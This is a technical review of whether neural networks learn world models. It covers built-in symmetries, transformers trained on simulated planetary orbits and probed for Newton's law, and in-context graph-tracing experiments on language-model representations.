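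Smaller studies also have mixed results. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), equivariant networks predicted a measure of molecular alignment in new cases better than ordinary networks trained with augmentation. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that an equivariant network's error on small molecules fell faster than an augmented network's as data increased, but that the augmented network sometimes did better with the least data, where built-in symmetry should help most. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites a 2022 study of images on a sphere, in which larger models and datasets did not fully close the gap with equivariant networks. According to the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), many developers of molecular models are now relaxing or dropping exact symmetry, and systematic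 comparisons are still needed. Scale can therefore replace much of what built-in symmetry provides, but researchers don't yet agree on when this is more efficient.

### Constraints that data can overrule

An engineer who is unsure about a symmetry can make it a preference. One way is to add a penalty to the training objective when the predictions for an input and its mirror image differ. Suppose the true values differ by d, the learner has seen each input n times, and the penalty is λ times the squared difference between its two predictions. Minimising the total squared error plus the penalty gives predictions that differ by

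d · n / (n + 2λ)

With λ = 10, the learner reproduces 20% of the true difference after 5 examples of each input and 90% after 180. A hard constraint corresponds to an infinite λ, which keeps the learned difference at zero however much data there is. A soft constraint with a fixed λ only delays learning. If λ grows in proportion to the amount of data, the learner never reproduces the full difference. This happens when a program averages both the errors and the penalty over all examples.

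AlphaFold 2 combined hard and soft constraints. Its structure module could break the bonds between neighboring amino acids while it rearranged the chain, which let it adjust all parts at once. A penalty added late in training encouraged correct bonds.

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) tests a training objective that encourages a transformer's internal representations to rotate with the molecule. Compared with augmentation alone, it reduced the error in forces from 600 to 255 millielectronvolts per ångström. It also halved the error in energies, but this advantage disappeared when both models trained on up to four million molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had less success with a simpler method, training the network on five additional rotated copies of each molecule. This required six times as much computation and did not improve the exponent.

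Augmentation can also do harm when a symmetry is false. If a program turns 6s upside down and still labels them "6", the network learns to confuse 6s with 9s, just as a symmetric architecture would force it to. But an engineer can correct the examples and continue training the same network, whereas a false symmetry in the architecture requires a new design.

Equivariant networks sometimes need an additional input. For example, an equivariant network that receives no information about gravity cannot predict that a perfect ball released at rest will fall. Rotating the ball about its centre doesn't change the input, so the predicted movement must also stay the same under every rotation. Only zero movement meets that condition, so the network has to predict that the ball will stay where it is. Brehmer and colleagues solved this by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotating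 it together with the scene.

### Finding out whether a symmetry holds

Building a correct symmetry into a network lets it learn from fewer examples and apply what it has learned to orientations it has never seen. If the symmetry is false, some error will remain however much data the network trains on. Even a correct symmetry can reduce accuracy, because it may hide useful regularities in the training data. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes such a case, in which a network learns to draw samples from probability distributions. A version with built-in symmetry under changes of scale did better than an ordinary version on altered problems but was somewhat less accurate on the kind it had trained on. The ordinary version had probably learned the typical scale of the training problems, which was misleading elsewhere.

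Engineers can test a symmetry before they build it in. They can look for pairs of inputs that the symmetry treats as equivalent but that have different correct answers, and use how often such pairs occur to calculate the lowest error a symmetric network could reach. They can also train an ordinary network without augmentation. If its predictions change when they rotate the input, and it is more accurate on new data than a symmetric network, the symmetry is probably false. To measure how far a network departs from a symmetry, they can use the variance that Shen and colleagues calculate or the relative error in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026). For a single linear layer, this relative error is the size of f(g·x) − g·f(x) divided by the sizes of the weights and the input, so rescaling the layer does not affect it.

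All these tests require data from both sides of the supposed symmetry, such as upright and tilted scenes. If every training scene is upright, an ordinary network can make no training errors however it treats tilted scenes, while a symmetric network will treat them like upright ones. The training data cannot show which treatment is right, so an engineer has to rely on physics or collect some tilted scenes.

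## Planetary orbits and Newton's law of gravitation

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. In 1687, Isaac Newton explained these ellipses by a force that pulls any two bodies together. The force is proportional to both masses, m₁ and m₂, and falls with the square of the distance r between them:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant. For a single planet and its star, Kepler's and Newton's models predict practically the same positions. Keyon Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the two models worked in essentially the same way on this one task.

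But Kepler's ontology contains ellipses, each with a size, shape and orientation, while Newton's contains masses, forces and accelerations. Newton's terms also apply to tides, falling apples and a planet pulled by two stars, which does not move in an ellipse.

Predicting a planet's positions does not strictly require even Kepler's ellipses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares them with a smooth curve drawn through Mars's recorded positions in the sky, plotted against the date. Kepler's model derives the same positions from a few numbers, such as the orbit's period and orientation. Accurate predictions therefore do not show which description a learned model uses.

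### Predicting positions in simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star and up to ten planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another because planets are so much lighter than stars. It recorded positions weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the other half, and the transformer was trained to predict each position from the earlier ones.

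To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide.

The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. By the study's figures, repeating the last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average position. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

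### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether the transformer had learned more than how to continue orbits, Vafa and colleagues used their inductive bias probe. The researcher first has to propose a world model. Here it was Newton's, in which the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. The test then has five steps:

1. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. In each dataset, the correct output is a different weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state.
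2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained transformer on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their outputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, calculate how much the outputs differ, averaged over the copies.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

In the simplest form, the difference between two inputs x and x′ is

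d(x, x′) = average over datasets D of ( m_D(x) − m_D(x′) )²

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. Suppose three copies give 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 for one input and 2.1, −0.9 and 0.6 for another. Then d is 0.01, so the copies treat the two inputs almost alike. If the oracle also treats them alike, they are in similar states and the transformer has passed for this pair.

The probe tests whether the outputs depend on the state, not whether any single output is correct, because 100 examples can be extrapolated in many ways. The orbit model's outputs mostly did not depend on the state. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

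A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so no learner could infer this mass from the positions alone, which arguably gives the oracle an unfair advantage. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the heavier body moves in the smaller orbit and the positions do contain information about both masses. They also made the test easier by fine-tuning on two outputs from each orbit and asking only for the remaining outputs of the same orbits, but the results were still poor.

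### Testing for the law of force

The group then fine-tuned the orbit model to predict gravitational force. They gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

A larger test used only the strength of the force. The training data contained 9,000 simulated systems and two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. These two labels should help a lot, because the masses in a system never change. For example, a model that has learned the inverse-square law can use a force of 8 at a distance of 1 to calculate that the force at a distance of 2 is 8/4 = 2.

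To find out what rule the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression. This is a computer search through formulas, built here from the two masses, the distance and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It looks for a short formula that fits the numbers well. They ran it on five random samples of the model's predictions, with these results (m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's):

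| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When the group applied the same search to an oracle that averaged the two most similar known states, the search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so it was able to find the law.

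Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, so the five formulas are attempts to describe a single function. When no short formula fits a function well, a search for one may return almost any formula. The table is therefore good evidence that the model did not follow the inverse-square law, but weak evidence that it contained several laws.

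The group also tried o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received a planet's 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. Newton's law appears many times in such models' training text, so they failed to apply a law they could have stated. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

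### Othello and positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues found similar weaknesses in domains without physics, including a toy world of an object on a line. When the line had two positions, the models extrapolated largely according to the object's position, but their scores fell as the number of positions rose to five. Transformers did worse than the other designs, most of which were recurrent. With five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating equal positions alike and 0.92 for telling different ones apart, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Recurrent networks had a similar advantage on parity.

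The other domain was Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The training data consisted only of lists of moves from 20 million games. The models' top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. Which moves are legal depends on the positions and colors of the discs, so one might expect these models to represent the board.

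Yet the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to move lists that lead to the same board, no better than an untrained one (0.71). It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, well below the untrained transformer's 0.84.

The researchers suspected that the models were grouping states that allow the same next moves. On a line of five positions, for example, the three middle positions all allow a step left, a step right or no step, so a model that only has to name a legal next step can treat them as one. Two different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling such boards apart was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five network designs showed this pattern in both domains. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, many of the boards were wrong but still had the correct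 legal moves.

Grouping states in this way does not worsen a model's next-move predictions during training, but it becomes a problem in a task that depends on the ignored differences.

In another experiment, the group fine-tuned models to judge whether black or white had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without pretraining. Pretraining had clearly helped with a task about the board, even though it had not improved the transformer's probe scores. The probe measures how a model extrapolates from very few examples, so a low score does not mean that the model has learned nothing useful for other tasks.

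### Three missing assumptions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because its design reflected none of three general features of physical motion.

The first feature is that space is smooth, and the 7,000 bins hide this. Each bin has its own embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but at the start of training their embeddings are as unrelated as those of any other two bins, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are neighbors.

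Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the embeddings of Vafa's trained model, but the R² was only about 0.86. When they plotted the probe's estimates for points on a circular orbit, the points formed four blurred clusters instead of a circle. They argue that a model without accurate positions cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity.

They studied the effect of the bins in a simpler setting, with points that oscillate along a line. For V bins and D training tokens, the error of the learned map was roughly

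1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Lengthening the embeddings beyond about eight numbers hardly helped. Using fewer bins gives a better map but makes the predictions coarser. The simplest solution is to drop the bins and give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a model generating a long orbit uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors can build up. In their experiments, planets soon fell into the star or flew away. Rounding each position to the nearest bin limits this problem by removing small errors.

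To stabilize a model that works with ordinary numbers instead of bins, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, but not to the position the model had to predict. The model learned to predict the next position correctly even when the past positions were slightly wrong. With moderate noise, such models predicted orbits better than binned models at every amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse than binned models when data were plentiful, consistent with what Vafa's group had found.

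The remaining assumption is locality in time, meaning that a planet's next movement depends only on its present position and velocity. An ordinary transformer can use a thousand or more earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions their model could use, then tried to read both the gravitational force and the geometry of the ellipse from its activations. The geometry included the lengths of the ellipse's axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is.

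| Past positions the model can use | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The change between these extremes was gradual. Models with the same design, trained on the same orbits, developed a description close to Newton's or one close to Kepler's, depending on how much of the past they could use.

### Why two past positions are enough

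Let r(t) be the planet's position at time t, v its velocity and a its acceleration. Over a short interval Δ,

r(t+Δ) ≈ r(t) + vΔ + ½aΔ²

r(t−Δ) ≈ r(t) − vΔ + ½aΔ²

Adding the two lines removes the velocity, and rearranging gives

r(t+Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) + a(r(t))Δ²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path towards the star, and the acceleration due to gravity depends only on the planet's present position.

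For example, suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star for which GM = 1, where M is the star's mass, and let Δ be 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

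To predict well, a network that can use only two positions has to calculate something close to this last term. For a planet of fixed mass, the term is proportional to the force, so it is not surprising that a linear probe can recover the force almost perfectly.

The argument depends on two features of Liu and colleagues' data. All their stars had the same mass, so the acceleration at a given position was always the same. In Vafa's data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, and a learner cannot work out a star's mass from two positions of its planet. With a third position, the learner could use the equation to find the acceleration one step earlier, calculate the star's mass from it, and then predict the next position.

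The approximation also requires a short interval between observations. Half of Vafa's systems had six months between observations, and in that time the Earth moves to the opposite side of the Sun. The approximation is useless over such an interval, whereas an ellipse fitted to many earlier positions would still work. A context of two positions would therefore not have fixed Vafa's original experiment without changes to the data.

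### Choosing between ellipses and forces

It would be a mistake to think that each of Liu and colleagues' models contained only one of the two descriptions. When GM is known, a planet's distance r from the star and its speed v determine the size of its ellipse. Half the length of the long axis is

L = 1 / (2/r − v²/GM)

Two nearby positions give approximate values of r and v, so the model with two positions had enough information to calculate the ellipse. The model with 100 positions had enough to calculate the force, because the force depends only on the latest position. Much of the less favored description was still readable in both models, with an R² of about 0.9. Context length influenced which quantities the network computed in an easily readable form.

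Liu and colleagues regard the force-based description as deeper and suggest that it is needed for situations unlike the training data. They did not test this, and it is not obviously true of their own models. If the star became twice as heavy, a model that had learned the acceleration around a single kind of star would keep using the old values. A model with 100 past positions could in principle detect from them that the planet was moving faster. Newton's full law handles the change because it includes the star's mass, but training did not require either model to learn about mass.

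On familiar orbits, the ellipse-based model even made better forecasts, especially over many steps. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. A researcher searching for an unknown law who tried several context lengths and kept the model with the smallest forecasting error would therefore choose the ellipse-based model. Liu and colleagues preferred two positions because they already knew that Newton's law links acceleration to position. If forces depended on events long past, a model restricted to two positions could not express the correct law.

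The linear probes have a similar limitation, which the group acknowledges. The researchers found force and ellipses because they looked for them. A probe cannot reveal an unfamiliar quantity that nobody has thought to test for, and it does not produce a formula. The group also did not fine-tune their models on new tasks, so they showed that the model represented force but not that it could use force for anything besides predicting the next position.

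### Was the force already in the original model?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa's test, by changing the model's parameters, destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left the pretrained parameters unchanged and trained only a linear probe on the activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning on forces. A linear probe applied directly to the input positions reached 0.45, so some of the probe's accuracy came from the transformer's processing of those positions.

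Fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers most, and afterwards the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from those layers. The group blames the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This criticism is reasonable for the test on our own solar system but applies less clearly to the larger test, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing its stars from the full range of masses.

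Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In simulations of exploding stars, a network had failed to learn the motion of the gas, and a linear probe could recover almost no information about energy from the network. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71. Internò and colleagues argue that the network learned the new task from the fine-tuning data, not from its pretraining.

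Their own evidence for Newton's law is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. When they applied symbolic regression to the probe's output, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus an extra term made of sines, and the inverse-square part included neither of the two masses. A shorter candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), increases with distance, whereas gravity decreases.

The two groups' results can both be correct. A simple probe could estimate the force from information in the pretrained model, but the model did not rely on this information when it learned a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues had objected to linear probes for this reason. Internò and colleagues add that poor performance after fine-tuning does not show that the information was missing beforehand. Their result also counts against Liu and colleagues' claim that poor embeddings rule out a usable estimate of the force, because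 later layers can apparently make up for some of the disorder in the embeddings.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and gave transformers hints about physics during training. In one version, the model also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit (Kepler's second law in modern terms). The forecasts didn't use this extra output, but their average squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU. The runs without the hint varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In another comparison, all models predicted positions relative to the star, and adding a component that used the distances and relative motion of the bodies reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.06.

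These hints helped much less with predicting the force. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 25 labelled forces per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An ordinary model scored 0.34 and the best version 0.54. If every predicted direction were off by the same angle, those scores would correspond to errors of about 70° and 57°. Each score comes from a single pretraining run, but the results suggest that a model can become much better at forecasting orbits while remaining poor at identifying the force.

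Training on more data may not solve the problem either. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five network designs on eight kinds of physical system. More complex data, pretraining and larger models improved some results but did not reliably make the models accurate outside their training range.

### Building in Newton's laws of motion

A few years before these experiments, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered the law of gravitation from real observations. They used 30 years of data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their model was a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each possible interaction as a line between two points. It works in four steps:

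1. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes their relative position and an adjustable number for each body, and outputs a force.
2. The force on one body is the exact opposite of the force on the other. This is Newton's third law.
3. The program adds up the forces on each body and divides the sum by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, so the number plays the role of mass.
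4. Training compares these accelerations with the observed ones and adjusts both the neural network and the masses.

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) introduced the idea of matching parts of a network to forces and their sums. Lemos and colleagues also used only relative positions and augmented their data with random rotations.

After training the network, the researchers applied symbolic regression only to the part that calculates forces. The search tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law. The learned masses had an average error of about 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose forecasts drifted after several months. With the refitted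 masses, it did about as well as it did with the true masses.

This is a much stronger result than a readable force inside a transformer, because it is an explicit law that includes the masses and applies at any distance. But the design already contained most of Newton's ontology. It assumed a force between each pair of bodies and a fixed number for each body's resistance to acceleration. The network had to learn only the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only with such assumptions, and they argue that nobody can discover a theory without some.

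Liu and colleagues assumed much less, giving their model no concept of mass and no rule that forces come in opposite pairs. They obtained a representation of force around only one kind of star, and could recognise it only because they knew what to look for. None of these experiments shows a network arriving at Newton's concepts from positions alone and then using them for new problems. They also don't show that a transformer could never do so, because the researchers tested only particular designs and training data. Another approach to finding laws uses language-model agents that choose their own experiments.

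Good assumptions also cannot supply information missing from the data. In Lemos and colleagues' first round of training, the largest errors were in the masses of bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Gravity accelerates a light planet and a heavy one equally, so a planet's own orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. Observing the same orbits for another 30 years would add little information. Astronomers measured both planets' masses precisely by tracking spacecraft that flew past them.

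## Familiar words given new meanings in a prompt

The orbit models learned from millions of simulated solar systems, but a language model learning in context has to pick up a new structure from a single prompt. For example, if a prompt announces a new product called Strawberry, the model should stop treating the word as the name of a fruit. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) studied what happens inside a model when a prompt gives familiar words new relations to one another.

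In their graph-tracing task, the researchers randomly assign ordinary words to the points of a grid or a ring. For the grid, a program walks at random between neighboring points and writes down the word at each one. For the ring, it lists random pairs of neighbors. The model receives only these words and has to continue with any word that neighbors the last one.

Four words can be arranged in a ring in the order apple, hammer, orange, nail, and back to apple. A walk on the ring might produce "apple hammer orange hammer apple nail orange nail". The valid next words after "apple" are "hammer" and "nail". Apple and orange are related in meaning, as are hammer and nail, but these are the two pairs that never occur side by side in the walk.

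Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and obtained similar results with four other small models. They averaged each word's activations over the last 50 words of the prompt. They then plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The 16 words from a 4-by-4 grid formed no clear pattern when the prompt was short, but with a long prompt the plot for layer 26 showed the grid, slightly squeezed at the edges. Earlier layers kept more of the words' ordinary meanings. When apple and orange were on opposite sides of a ring, their averages were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite by layer 26.

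As the prompt grew longer, the probability the model gave to valid next words rose slowly at first, then much faster past a certain length. This length was greater for larger grids.

### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the activations match the new structure, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors in the grid or ring and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the total squared distance between the average activations of neighboring words.

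Suppose the words in the ring of four start out arranged by meaning, with apple at (0, 0), orange at (0, 1), hammer at (3, 0) and nail at (3, 1). After a long walk, they form a square with sides of length 1, in the order of the ring.

| Pair | Neighbors in the ring? | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, hammer | yes | 9 | 1 |
| hammer, orange | yes | 10 | 1 |
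| orange, nail | yes | 9 | 1 |
| nail, apple | yes | 10 | 1 |
| apple, orange | no | 1 | 2 |
| hammer, nail | no | 1 | 2 |

The energy falls from 38 to 4, but part of this fall is only shrinkage. The energy would be zero if all four words had the same activations, even though those activations would contain no map. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the energy by the total over all pairs. The ratio here falls from 38/40, or 0.95, to 4/8, or 0.5, which is the lowest possible value for this ring. A fall in this ratio means that neighbors have moved closer together relative to other pairs. It does not show how this happened or whether the model uses the arrangement.

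In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model finds the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions.

### When the words already have an order

The days of the week are a harder case, because language models already represent them as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days, placed them on a new ring and gave Llama pairs of neighbors from it. The calendar ring still occupied the two directions of greatest variation in Llama's activations, and the new ring appeared in the next two. Llama's predictions followed the calendar at first, but soon stopped doing so and gradually came to follow the new ring.

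A stated rule can have a stronger effect than a list of examples. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that a shuffled order of the days was the only valid one, then compared the distances between the days' activations with the distances between the days in each order. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and about zero for the calendar order. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the calendar order, and a version of Park's 8-billion-parameter Llama formed hardly any map of the stated order.

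The two studies also read the activations at different places in the prompt. Park and colleagues read them at the words themselves, while David and Fomin read them at the end, just before the answer. Even in the large Gemma model, the activations at the name of the day still followed the calendar. The model may therefore keep the old structure at the word and apply the new one later in processing.

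David and Fomin also tested whether the model used the new order. They asked Gemma which day follows a given day and replaced that day's activations with those of another day. Gemma then always named the day that follows the replacement in whichever order the prompt had specified.

### Could averaging produce the same map?

Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbors on the grid, so a model could produce a map of the grid by mixing each word's activations with those of the word before it. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model does this, and that it solves the task by copying.

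An induction circuit is a well-known copying mechanism in transformers. It consists of two kinds of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer:

1. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each position. After "apple hammer", the position of "hammer" also carries a trace of "apple".
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head looks for positions that carry a trace of "apple", finds "hammer" and raises its probability as the next word.

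Every word the circuit copies in this way is a valid neighbor, so the circuit can do the task without a map of the whole grid.

The first step also produces the map. Arditi gave 16 words random activations and added to each the average of its neighbors' activations. After one such step, the plot showed a clear 4-by-4 grid. To see why in the ring of four, let a, h, o and n be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for apple, hammer, orange and nail, so that all pairs start equally far apart. After the averaging step, apple is a + (h + n)/2 and orange is o + (h + n)/2. Subtracting them cancels the shared part and leaves a − o, which has a squared length of 2. Apple minus hammer is (a − h − o + n)/2, which has a squared length of 1. The other pairs work out the same way, giving exactly the square in the table above.

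Arditi tested the explanation on Llama itself by switching off some of its 1,024 attention heads. The model normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. This fell to about 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads and 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, but only to about 85% without 32 random heads. The grid disappeared from the plot when the previous-token heads were off. It remained when the induction heads were off, so the model could have a recognisable map and still do the task badly.

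Arditi concedes that one averaging step does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) explain more in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their account, averaging repeats from layer to layer and becomes more accurate as the prompt grows. They prove that this makes differences between neighbors fade relative to gradual changes across the whole grid. The words' ordinary meanings fade too, because they vary haphazardly between neighbors. The energy does not fall to zero, because the gradual changes remain. The proof takes the attention pattern as given, but the kinds of attention it assumes accounted for more than 70% of the connections the group measured in Llama.

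### Tests of the copying explanation

Park and colleagues considered a simple form of copying, in which a model predicts perfectly if the current word has already appeared in the prompt. For a grid of 25 words, their formula predicts that such a copier would be about 98% accurate after 100 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then faster, which did not fit this curve. But the comparison rules out only an ideal copier, and Llama generally did worse than the copier on hexagonal grids, so the mismatch does not suggest that Llama used a more sophisticated method.

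Park and colleagues also moved the activations of the last word to another word's position on the map. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbor of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that contained most of the map, and the probability the model assigned to valid next words fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect.

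The model uses information in those directions, so the map is not just a byproduct. But a copying circuit needs some of the same information. It has to identify the current word and find positions that carry a trace of it, so disturbing the map could also disturb the copying. Ransome similarly concludes that the map is a substantial part of how the copying heads work, but not all of it.

A better test uses a step that never occurs in the prompt, because a circuit that copies pairs has nothing to copy. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, ran such a test on Gemma-2-27B. Each point of a hidden 4-by-4 grid stood for four words with related meanings, such as four animals or four foods. Each step of a walk on the grid added one of that point's four words, chosen at random, to the prompt. The researchers kept certain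 word pairs out of the prompt even though their points were neighbors. For example, the animals might be next to the foods, but "horse" would never be followed by "bread". After a long prompt, the model still favored these unseen neighbors over words from non-neighboring points, though less strongly than it favored neighbors that had already appeared in sequence.

This is the best evidence against copying of exact pairs. It is weaker evidence for a map of the grid, because the words at each point were already similar. A model given "cow bread" could extend it to "horse bread" by treating "horse" like "cow", without representing how the 16 points are arranged.

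Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama a mixture of walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two kinds of walk were mixed equally, both shapes appeared in the activations, in separate directions, whereas the group would expect pure copying to produce a single blend. When they transferred late-layer activations from a run on a grid prompt to a run on a ring prompt, the model favored grid neighbors, even pairs that the ring prompt had never contained. They conclude that copying and inference about the structure operate in parallel.

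The transfer is inconclusive because the activations came from a run whose own prompt could have contained those pairs. The energy measure also failed to support the plots. In the group's figures for the ring, the normalised energy rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.83, as the ring became easier to see, although the difference is within the measurement's spread.

### Representing a structure and using it

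Lepori and colleagues tested what four open models can do with the map, whatever produces it. The models were Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each test used 1,000 random assignments of words to points on a grid or line of 16 or 25 points.

The researchers first made a small change to the original task. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with a valid next word. The models were reliable when they continued the walk but struggled when they had to reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. Their maps were about equally good in both versions, and longer walks did not help.

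Copying would explain this result well. An induction circuit looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When the model starts its reply, that token is a formatting marker that never occurred in the walk, so the circuit has nothing from the walk to copy.

The group's main test, adaptive world modeling, requires more than predicting the next step. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, but does not state the rule or show the grid. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. Most prompts contained ten examples.

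All four models did poorly. The best results were about 40% correct, on the 16-point grid, for rules of one and two steps. For one-step rules, a model that guessed a word that had occurred next to the given one would be right about 52% of the time on a line and 32% on a grid. Guessing could also get a third of the two-step answers right. The two-step rule pairs each of the eight words in the top half of the grid with one in the bottom half, and the prompt's six examples use 12 of the 16 words, so a model could guess from the three unused words other than the one in the question.

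When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. The models could therefore often infer the rule from the examples, but had difficulty getting the positions from the walk. Lepori and colleagues also found that the normalised energy was higher for the words in the examples than for the same words in the walk, so the map had partly broken down by the time the model had to use it. They call such representations "inert". Similarly, being able to read the force from the orbit models did not mean that they would use it in a new task.

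Hosseini and colleagues treated the activations for successive words as a path and measured how sharply it turned. In ordinary text and in walks on a grid, the path became straighter as the prompt grew. In question-and-answer tasks, such as naming the capital of a country, the path through the answer became no straighter with more examples, even though they analysed only correct answers. Models appear to use different methods for continuing a sequence and for answering from examples. A geometric change that accompanies learning in one kind of prompt may be absent in another, so the fading map alone does not show that the information was gone, and the low accuracy is stronger evidence of that.

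### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were among the strongest models of 2025. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so they could in principle reconstruct the grid in words. The prompts contained enough information for this, because a 5-by-5 grid has 40 connections and a 1,500-step walk crosses each one about 37 times on average.

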